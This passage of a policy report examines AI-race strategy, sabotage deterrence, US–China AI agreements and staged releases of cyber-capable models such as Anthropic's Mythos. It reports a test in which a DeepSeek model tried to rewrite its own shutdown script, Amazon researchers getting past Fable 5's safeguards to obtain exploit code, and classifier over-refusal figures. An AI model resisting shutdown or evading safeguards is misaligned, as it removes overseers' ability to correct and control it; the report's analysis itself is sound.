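The bargaining example shows why the speed of B's decline matters. If B's chance of prevailing falls from 45% to 40% in a year, B can wait that year, see what A offers and still fight for an expected net gain of 20 points instead of 25. If it falls to 10% within the year, B would expect to lose more than it gained by fighting later, so it has to decide now whether to fight. A slower decline gives B time to catch up and A time to make concessions, though B may still end up at 10%.

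Pruet and colleagues are particularly interested in a case between the extremes, which they call "spiky AI", where systems have extraordinary abilities in a few areas, such as cybersecurity. Of the three cases, this is the closest to what happened in 2026. The general capability index rose fairly steadily, while in about two months the best models went from finishing half of a 32-step simulated attack to finishing all of it. A rival could therefore face an abrupt change in one field and gradual change in most others.

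Steady technical progress can also have abrupt military effects. The paper's example is planning. Some military moves look attractive until a planner looks far enough ahead. If a move's drawback appears only at the eighth decision, a system that plans seven decisions ahead will miss it, while one that plans eight ahead will avoid the move. A small improvement in planning then lets one side set traps that the other can't detect.

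Even gradual progress may be too fast for a navy to keep up with. Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress at the old rate, and the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, which will carry American nuclear missiles, would not yet have gone on its first deployment. The paper's argument about incentives is a thought experiment, though, and none of the security experts interviewed for it was confident about predicting the future.

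### Why belief can be enough

A mistaken belief that A will gain a decisive advantage can cause a crisis. Suppose B thinks there is a probability q that A will gain such an advantage and use it, which would reduce B's chance of prevailing from 45% to 10%. Waiting is then worth 45 − 35q points to B. If q is above 57%, that is less than the 25 points B expects from going to war now, so B would start a war even if A's systems later proved useless in combat.

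Two states can also go to war because they disagree about the present balance of power. Suppose B believes it has a 75% chance of prevailing today, and A believes its own chance is 70%. After subtracting the cost of war, B expects 55 points from fighting and A expects 50. These add up to 105, so no division of 100 points satisfies both. Such disagreements are likely because AI capability is hard to measure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also warns that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already broken into its systems.

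Hiding capabilities might calm a race between developers, in line with the racing model's finding that ignorance is safest, but it could also lead governments to fight because each side expects to win. Pruet and colleagues suggest two measures that would make national strength in AI easier to compare: how much AI output a country can sustain at a given quality, and how long it would take to redirect its computing power in an emergency. Publishing these figures could reduce miscalculation, although a state that found itself far behind might be more alarmed than before.

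A race also raises the risk of war by speeding up military automation, which leaves people less time to decide in a crisis. A state that is losing ground might even automate the launch of its nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

### Racing to a safe margin

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to race so that it can slow down later. With a healthy lead, it could use some of its extra months to make its systems safe before setting safety rules for the world. The racing model partly supports him, since a lead of 0.4 allows four times as much safety as a lead of 0.1.

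*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that he seems to assume China would not attack first. The United States would then have to frighten China into accepting its rules, or disarm it without unacceptable losses. The plan also depends on the American government wanting to use its lead for safety, and the paper finds little sign that the Trump administration does. A monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator at home.

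Supporters of racing can reply that a race will happen anyway and that a careless winner elsewhere would be worse. Whether they are right depends on China. The paper finds neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. It quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, who concludes that the story of such a race has been constructed almost entirely by people and organisations associated with the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the government believes the story.

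China could have a secret programme that its public behaviour doesn't reveal. But if China isn't racing, an American sprint could prompt it to start, which would do serious harm for the sake of a lead that may not last. In the gap model, a leader that stopped improving would lose half its lead in about four months if followers kept closing in at the present rate.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

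*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes to deter states from seeking a decisive lead in AI through the threat of sabotage. If every state expected its rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance, none would make one. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, echoing the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state could begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a rival's training runs and, if those failed, attack its power supplies or data centres.

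Sabotage could prevent a war by giving the weaker state a less damaging option than fighting. In the bargaining example, if B believes it can disrupt A's programme enough to keep its own later chance at 30%, it prefers waiting to fighting. This works only if A doesn't treat the sabotage as an act of war.

Critics such as Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, writing in 2025, doubt that the threat of mutual AI sabotage would work. One difficulty is that sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, and nothing obvious marks when ordinary research becomes a bid for dominance. Nuclear deterrence, by contrast, threatens punishment after an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage may also gain too little time. If B is six months behind and each successful operation delays A by two months, B needs three successes just to catch up.

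Advocates can answer that deterrence doesn't need certainty. A government may hesitate to spend billions on a project that it has a one in three chance of losing to sabotage. The saboteur has a motive besides rivalry, because an AI that escaped its builders' control would endanger everyone. This reply is reasonable, but the threat is believable only if the saboteur's intelligence services can tell what is going on inside a data centre.

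Preparing for sabotage may also make an arms race worse. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, describe how a state can gain by degrading its rival's chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workforce, as well as by building up its own. They give Iran's use of drones against data centres as an example of a direct attack. Their model is a diagram of possible causes and effects, without data to test it, but it identifies a real problem. Cities need electricity and water too, so an attack meant to slow an AI project could look like an attack on the population.

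### Demonstrated restraint

Patell and Guest propose that the United States convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. They answer the possible objection that this concedes too much by arguing that it serves American interests, because a preventive war would be extremely damaging even to the winner. They add that the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability during the Cold War, even though this made it less able to win a nuclear war.

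A public promise could help by giving the United States something to lose if it broke its word. But a decisive advantage could be worth far more than a reputation. In the bargaining example, if A promises to leave B with 25 points when B's strength would get it only 10, A gains 15 by cheating. The promise is believable only if A would lose more than 15 by breaking it. American voters might not punish a president who broke such a promise to a foreign adversary, and other states might no longer be able to.

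A rival may trust the present American government and still fear the next one, or fear how overwhelming power would change the people who now seem trustworthy. Patell and Guest therefore also consider measures that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to abuse its advantage. They discuss writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave, and using hardware to keep AI systems from having certain capabilities. The strongest of these measures depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

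Patell and Guest concede that restraint probably wouldn't reassure a rival that was sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. But they argue, more hopefully, that no rival is likely to be so sure. In the example, B attacks if q is above 57%. Suppose B puts an 85% chance on each of three things: that a decisive advantage is possible, that A will get it if so, and that A would then use it against B. Multiplying these gives a q of 61%, so B attacks. If A's assurances lower only the last figure, to 75%, q falls to 54% and B waits.

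This is the best argument for restraint, because partial success is useful and a rival needs reassurance only until it expects to catch up. It also means careless rhetoric, such as the American government's talk of "global dominance", can do harm by raising a rival's estimate of the last figure.

### Agreed limits and verification

Limits on AI development reduce the causes of both dangers, which are the pressure to cut corners and the fear of a sudden shift in power. The main difficulty is cheating. If both teams in the earlier race, with a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, agreed to take every precaution, the follower would expect 0.5 by keeping the agreement. It could win and expect about 0.9 by secretly reducing its safety to just under 0.9.

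Inspectors could remove the temptation to cheat if they were likely enough to catch cheating before the race ended. If discovery led both teams back to the unrestrained race, in which the follower expects only 0.1, the follower would gain from cheating only if the chance of discovery was below 50%. A larger lead would make the inspectors' work easier. With a lead of 0.4, the follower would have to reduce its safety to just under 0.6, which is harder to hide and raises its expected value only from 0.5 to 0.6.

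*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports proposals ranging from restrictions on superintelligence to a worldwide moratorium on frontier development. It discusses whether states could verify such an agreement and would accept the necessary monitoring. Even a good agreement may not last, because better algorithms will probably allow people to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Supporters can reply that a delay of several years is still valuable if researchers use it to make AI safer.

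The paper presents joint research on safety as more promising, and such research might succeed even if states can't agree on limits. If both countries learn how to keep advanced AI under control, it matters less which of them builds it first. Joint research would require less intrusive monitoring than a ban, though states might hesitate to share methods that also make their rival's AI more useful.

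### What the United States and China agreed in autumn 2026

The two governments published similar terms after President Xi's visit to Washington in September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The governments set up a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to establish a communication channel for incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI".

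These terms don't limit what either country may build, and they don't provide for inspections. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

Two other steps concern crises and nuclear weapons more generally. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, citing the South China Morning Post, US and Chinese defence officials held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication on 2 and 3 November. The Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement. On 19 November, China, Russia and the United States issued a joint declaration, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints in full. In it, they promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks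 and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but they don't mention AI.

Officials have claimed more than these documents contain. In a speech reported on 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Such an exchange would be a small step towards joint safety research. It is unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place.

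The most important claim came from Bessent the day after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. He told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The American broadcaster VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

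The Chinese account supports Bessent only in part. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination to ensure that AI always remains under human control, a much broader statement that doesn't mention military decisions. Bessent, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), ruled out autonomy for "major military actions". Each side could then decide that a drone strike or a cyberattack is minor. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

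Neither government has stopped competing. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that the two countries could work together on safeguards but added that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted in the article, thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. The written terms fit that description well. They don't limit the size of the lead, so they do little to ease a rival's fear of falling far behind.

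The channel could still prevent a war that neither side wants. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test that went wrong, American officials could quickly explain that their government had not ordered it. This would work only if China believed them and both sides kept the line open. In August 2022, China suspended a hotline with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In November 2023, the two governments agreed to restore it, but UA.News reports that they used it little afterwards. Trump and Xi could strengthen the new arrangements when they next meet, which is expected to be at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

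## Deciding how to release a system that is ahead of the rest

A developer whose system can do something no public system can must decide who gets it first. The choice is hardest when the capability helps both attackers and defenders, as finding software flaws does. Releasing the system to everyone at once lets defenders start fixing flaws, but attackers can start exploiting them the same day. If the developer withholds it from everyone, the flaws remain unfixed until a rival builds a similar system.

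### Release options

In a general release, anyone can pay to use the system on the developer's servers. The developer can also offer it to everyone but block certain capabilities, usually with classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and stop dangerous requests. Other options are trusted access, internal use by the developer's staff, and open weights.

| Option | Defenders | Attackers | Rival developers | The developer |
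|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release | Full use for anyone who pays | The same, until the developer notices and bans them | Outputs to distil | Most revenue |
| Capabilities blocked | Routine security work, with some wrong refusals | Little, unless they get around the block | Outputs in other fields | Most of the revenue, and the cost of safeguards |
| Trusted access | Full use for vetted users | Only what they get through stolen accounts or insiders | Few outputs | Fewer customers, and power over who gets help |
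| Internal use only | Only the fixes that the developer passes on | Nothing, unless they steal the weights | Nothing to copy | Sole use, but no sales |
| Open weights | Full, private and permanent use | The same, with no monitoring | The whole model | Wide adoption, but no control |

The options also differ in whether the developer can reverse its decision. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody can contain an open-weight model after its release and that others can train it further to get around its safeguards. With a hosted model, the developer can ban a user, tighten a filter or withdraw the model. A developer that is unsure how dangerous its system is therefore has good reason to start with few users and add more later.

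That permanence also makes open weights attractive to many users. A hospital that runs a downloaded model can keep patient data on its own computers, and no company can cut off its access to the model.

### How much a head start is worth

The main argument for trusted access is that it gives defenders a head start. They can use the system to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything equivalent. A simple formula gives the share of all flaws that they fix in time:

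share fixed = c × (1 − 2^(−T/h))

Here T is the head start in months, h is the number of months defenders need to fix half of the remaining flaws, and c is the share of exposed systems that defenders run.

Suppose defenders have a four-month head start and fix half of the remaining flaws every two months. They fix 50% of the flaws in their systems in the first two months and another 25% in the next two, for a total of 75%. If they run only 60% of the exposed systems, they fix 45% of all the flaws. The table uses the same illustrative rate.

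| Head start | Fixed by those with access | Total if they run 60% of systems | Total if they run 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| 4 months | 75% | 45% | 60% |
| 7 months | 91% | 55% | 73% |
| 12 months | 98% | 59% | 79% |

Each extra month of head start helps less than the one before. Doubling the head start from four months to eight raises the total from 45% to 56%, but no head start can raise it above 60% unless more defenders get access. Widening access to 80% of systems raises the total more than those four extra months would.

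Wider access also makes a leak more likely. If each organisation has a 0.1% chance per month of letting an attacker in, a programme with 50 members has an 18% chance of at least one leak in four months, and one with 200 members has a 55% chance. Suppose a programme covers 90% of systems, but a leak gives attackers the model after two months. By then its members have fixed 45% of all flaws, the same share as in a programme that covers 60% of systems and lasts the full four months.

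Counting the flaws fixed overstates the protection, because an attacker may need only one that remains. If every system has three flaws and defenders have a 75% chance of fixing each, only 42% of their systems end up with none. With a seven-month head start, 76% do. A longer head start therefore helps systems with many flaws more than the table suggests.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

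Anthropic tried a large-scale head start with Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April, the company announced access for 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and for more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Before the launch, the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it.

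By 22 May, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare alone had found 400 of that severity among 2,000 bugs. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. (The two versions contain different code, so the model may not explain the whole difference.)

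Volunteers who maintain open-source software fixed flaws much more slowly. Of about 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them by 22 May, they had patched 75. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but if that average covers only patched flaws, it leaves out the slow cases. Some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

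The backlog of unpatched flaws kept growing. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the company's count for 22 May as 1,596 flaws of all severities reported and 97 patched. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) put the figures at 5,087 reported and 629 patched.

These counts allow a rough check on the illustrative two months. If all the patches after 22 May went to flaws Anthropic had reported by then, maintainers fixed 532 of the 1,499 flaws still open on that date, or 35% in a little over five months. At that rate they would need about eight and a half months to fix half, and in a four-month head start they would fix 28% instead of 75%. The real rate may be slower, since some patches must have gone to later reports. It may also be faster, because Anthropic misses some patches and some of its reports are probably false alarms.

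In three weeks, users of Claude Security, an Anthropic tool for business customers, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already on general sale. Anthropic attributes the faster pace largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The comparison is loose because the flaws may have been easier, but it suggests that having people free to make repairs can matter more than having the best model.

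Anthropic and its reviewers were another bottleneck. By November its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them. The firms confirmed 94% as real, but only 1,862 of the reviewed findings had reached maintainers. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 without outside review.

The headline numbers also overstate how serious the flaws are. In the May update, reviewers confirmed that 91% of the open-source findings they had checked were real, but only 62% were of high or critical severity. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) later compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude had rated 91.5% of them as high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells its own data on vulnerabilities, but his comparison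 uses Anthropic's published records.

### Fable, Mythos and the verification programme

In April, Anthropic said that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available because it lacked safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. On 2 June, it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It then released one model in two versions. The public version, Claude Fable 5, blocked cyber work that could be used for attack as well as defence, while vetted users got Claude Mythos 5.

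In August Anthropic added a way to use Mythos 5 without giving it instructions. According to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), business customers can have the model scan their code and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, but they can't ask it to write an attack. This extends the model's help to a larger share of systems and makes a stolen account less useful to a criminal, though the thief might still learn about unpatched flaws in the victim's code.

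On 6 October, Anthropic expanded its existing verification scheme into three tiers and moved Glasswing's members into the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the conditions:

| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | 2 days |
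| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | 2 weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access. All three tiers cover the most capable Claude models, and Anthropic adjusts the safeguards to the tier. A maintainer who needs to confirm a flaw can therefore use Mythos without getting its help writing exploits. This is a sensible way to reach more defenders, because a leaked account in the largest tier does less damage than one in the smallest.

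OpenAI also gives vetted users more access than the public. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that the company was already vetting security researchers and organisations for access to models that could speed up their defensive work. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI said in the model's announcement that it planned to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

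### Defenders without access

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but only about 200 organisations had them. Axios reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying the company for access, which favours those that can afford lobbyists or already know someone there.

Anthropic can reply that the number of organisations is the wrong measure. It chose partners whose software many others depend on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. When such a partner fixes a flaw, its customers benefit without ever using Mythos. This is a good answer for widely used software, but these fixes don't help a hospital that runs a program written for it ten years ago, because no partner maintains that program.

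Patches from partners can put excluded defenders at greater risk for a while. An attacker can compare a program before and after a patch, find the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch. If four in five users install the patches before attackers exploit the flaws, the 45% in the earlier example falls to 36%. Three security bodies warned in a joint report, cited by CyberScoop, that attackers using AI were likely to overwhelm organisations in the near term by exploiting flaws faster than defenders could patch them.

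The October programme reduces the problem, since individual researchers and bug hunters can now apply. But some applicants can prove they are trustworthy more easily than others. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credential needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work, and a competent new firm may have none of these.

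Blocking capabilities has a different drawback, because classifiers also stop legitimate work. When Fable 5 came out, Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the safeguards might divert some legitimate security work away from the model. Even approved users may run into refusals for work that their tier allows.

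Wrong refusals are common when attackers are rare. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 security requests are malicious, and that a classifier refuses 95% of the malicious requests and 5% of the legitimate ones. It refuses 95 malicious requests and 495 legitimate ones, so 84% of the requests it refuses are legitimate.

Developers can answer that a wrong refusal usually causes a delay, whereas a wrong approval could give a criminal a working exploit. Vetting also lets them relax the classifier for the people it most often stops by mistake. That works for planned research, but a company under attack can't wait two days for approval, so it needs to apply before an attack.

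### The developer's own interests

A limited release can also be good marketing. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also objected that almost nobody had patched the flaws and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without details.

His denial seems too strong, since XBOW called Mythos Preview a significant step up over all existing models on its test of website exploits. But Anthropic's lead was short, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated network in the same month.

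Schneier's complaint about secrecy is stronger. Publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, so Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, which lets outsiders check later that the company hasn't changed the details. But the fingerprints don't make the company's totals reliable. Around the end of August, Garrity found 421 patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard but only 202 in its detailed list.

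Anthropic gave up sales by withholding the model, so a commercial motive doesn't mean the restriction is a mistake. The bigger worry is that a company with something to sell chooses which banks, security firms and countries get help first. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects, and letting that body choose the recipients would answer much of this objection.

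Holding a system back from customers also leaves the developer free to use it. Anthropic could use Mythos Preview for its own programming and research from April, while most customers had to wait until Fable 5 in June. During a gap like this, a developer can use the system to improve its next model, and its rivals can't buy the same help. The risk is greatest when a developer keeps a system for internal use only, which is why Cotra wants companies to sell any model they use themselves.

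Blocking one capability answers this objection better than withholding the whole model. Fable 5 gave the public most of what the underlying model could do, so Anthropic kept a private advantage only in the blocked fields. A developer that keeps an entire system internal because of its hacking skills should have to explain why it couldn't release the system with those skills blocked.

### Rivals' open releases and DeepSeek's conditions

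Critics of limited release also say that it is pointless if a rival will soon publish the weights of an equivalent model, but even a short head start gives defenders time to fix flaws. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and recent lags suggested that an open one might appear around November, which would make the head start seven months. At the illustrative rate of fixing, defenders with access would fix 91% of their flaws in that time. They would fix 43% if fixing half of them took eight and a half months, as estimated from the open-source figures.

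Some rivals may also hold back. On 3 December, DeepSeek published a 12-page policy summary with conditions for releasing its most capable models. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company remains committed to open weights, but a model it approves for use on its own servers will no longer automatically qualify for download.

DeepSeek will assess each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Inc. Russia describes three levels:

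| Level | Capability in the field | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open models | Standard checks |
| L2 | Level with or above the best open models, but below the leading closed ones | Further risk assessment and approval by an internal ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | Proof of a sufficient safety margin |

If DeepSeek can't show the safety margin, it may delay the release, publish a different version or limit some capabilities. It will also test models it is considering offering for download without the protections on its servers, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). That is the right way to test them, because someone who downloads a model doesn't get those protections. In an outside evaluation reported by ChinaTechNews, a DeepSeek model tried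 to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them.

The policy compares models with one another and sets no fixed limit on what an open model can do. Suppose that in December DeepSeek had a model that could finish the 32-step simulated attack, as the best closed models could in April. If the closed models had improved since then, DeepSeek's model would probably be at L2, and the ethics committee could approve it. If another company had already published a slightly stronger model, DeepSeek's would be at L1.

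This approach is defensible because withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can download a better one. However, one careless release by any developer would lower DeepSeek's requirements for every less capable model. The strictest condition would also rarely apply while Chinese models are months behind American ones.

DeepSeek has not said that it will withhold any particular model, but its policy has changed since July, when its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that even the most powerful models would be open, according to Russian accounts quoted in AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой*. For a developer planning a head start, this change is weak evidence that open models might arrive later than the usual lag suggests. Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba can still publish their models whatever DeepSeek does.

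### Signs that a limited release is failing

A leak is the most obvious sign of failure, but its severity depends on what gets out. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic accidentally revealed the existence of Mythos Preview before the launch, through human error and a badly configured website system. That leak didn't give anyone access to the model. A stolen account would, but Anthropic could shut it down, and members who still use access keys must replace them at least every seven days. The most serious leak would be theft of the weights, which would permanently end the head start.

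Misuse of an account should show up as requests that have nothing to do with its owner's systems. Anthropic normally requires members of its verification programme to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse. But some organisations are exempt, and a thief using one of their accounts would be harder to notice.

Slow patching is easier to measure. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic reported about 650 open-source flaws a month and learned of about 100 patches a month. The number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. When reports outnumber patches by this much, finding more flaws adds little protection, and a list of thousands of unpatched flaws is worth stealing. The developer should then spend more on repairs. Anthropic began to do so in August, with a fund of $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software.

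The head start is also running out if other people find the same flaws before the developer reports them. Garrity counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck describes one case in which another finder, AISLE, discovered a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. If other researchers can find these flaws, attackers may be able to find them too, without reporting them.

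A developer should therefore test whether each strong open-weight release can find the unfixed flaws that the developer's own system has found. If the open model finds most of them, attackers can too. Restricting the developer's older system then mainly hinders defenders, so the developer should give as many of them access as it can.

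## Deciding whether governments should restrict access

A government can order every developer on its territory to hold back its systems, not just one, and can stop foreign rivals from buying the chips to build an equivalent. Government restrictions can therefore protect people for longer than a single developer's can, but mistaken ones also do more harm, because customers can't switch to another company in the same country.

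### Use, weights and compute

A state can restrict the use of a model, possession of its weights, or the compute a rival would need to build one like it. All three work only if there are few suppliers, rivals will take long enough to catch up, nothing leaks, and no equivalent is available elsewhere, but these conditions mean different things in each case.

| Restriction on | Few suppliers | A long enough lag | No leak | No equivalent elsewhere |
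|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a model | Every developer with the capability obeys the state | Longer than it takes to vet users | Few stolen accounts or ways around the safeguards | No foreign or open-weight model can do the same |
| Possession of weights | Few organisations hold copies | Too long for a thief to prefer waiting | Nobody steals or publishes even one copy | Nobody offers comparable weights for download |
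| Compute | Few companies make the chips | Long enough for a shortage to slow the rival's next models | Little smuggling or renting through intermediaries | The rival can't make enough good chips itself |

Restricting use is quick and easy to reverse, because the developer can refuse a customer and later readmit them. It works only until those customers can get the same help elsewhere, which has recently taken four to seven months for hacking skills. Mistakes in restricting weights are harder to undo, since nobody can recall a copied file.

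Compute has the fewest suppliers, because TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. But chip controls don't disable the chips a rival already owns or stop it from finishing a model it is already training. They can slow a country over several years, but they do almost nothing to keep it from getting a capability that an open model will have within months.

Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, calls the assumptions behind American restrictions "fairly stringent": the developers will comply, the technology won't leak, and nobody will replicate it. If each assumption has an independent 80% chance of holding for a year, the chance that all three hold is 51% for a year but 85% for three months. Restrictions are therefore easier to justify when they need to last only a few months.

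### The shut-off of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government vet their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later. Researchers at Amazon, which supplies Anthropic with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

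On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that both models were now subject to export controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the controls covered every location outside the United States and all foreign persons inside it. They also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

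On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations, and on 30 June, after 18 days, it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, prompt reports of serious ways around its safeguards, and staff and compute for joint research. Bove (2026) called the outcome "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

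The order met the condition about suppliers, since one company had the models and obeyed at once. It seems to have failed the condition about equivalents. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result. But Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said that almost nobody in cybersecurity believed the order had a factual basis.

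In the government's defence, Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, so a harmless way around Fable 5's safeguards might have led to a dangerous one. That risk justified testing the safeguards urgently, but it was a poor reason to restrict access by nationality, because an American criminal could have used the same technique and most of the foreigners who lost access had done nothing wrong.

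The order's legal basis is also uncertain. The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on rules that treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Rasser cites a Harvard Law Review analysis that points out that when a foreigner sends a request to a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country. An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

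### Who chose the customers

On 26 June, OpenAI said it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the Trump administration's request. At first, only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration, could use it, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI accepted this as a temporary step but objected to making it the long-term default.

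In July, CNBC reported that the White House was deciding which companies could use the newest models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a copy of the report on ChinaTechNews, cites two people familiar with the matter. One person said that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the partners in their access programmes. The White House had just launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, and a source said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of access. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. The official said that cooperation is voluntary and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

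The denial is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its customers needed the administration's approval. The denial may be accurate in a narrow legal sense, since nobody has pointed to a law that forced OpenAI to agree. But OpenAI had just watched the government shut off its main competitor's best models, so it had good reason to treat a request as an order.

The broader claim that every future list of partners needs approval rests on anonymous sources. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) repeats the claim but relies on CNBC, so it does not independently confirm it. When Anthropic published its verification tiers in October, the only government role it described was reviewing applications for the most sensitive tier. This suggests the government's control became narrower than the July reports predicted, although officials may also have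 made requests in private.

### The American rules in December 2026

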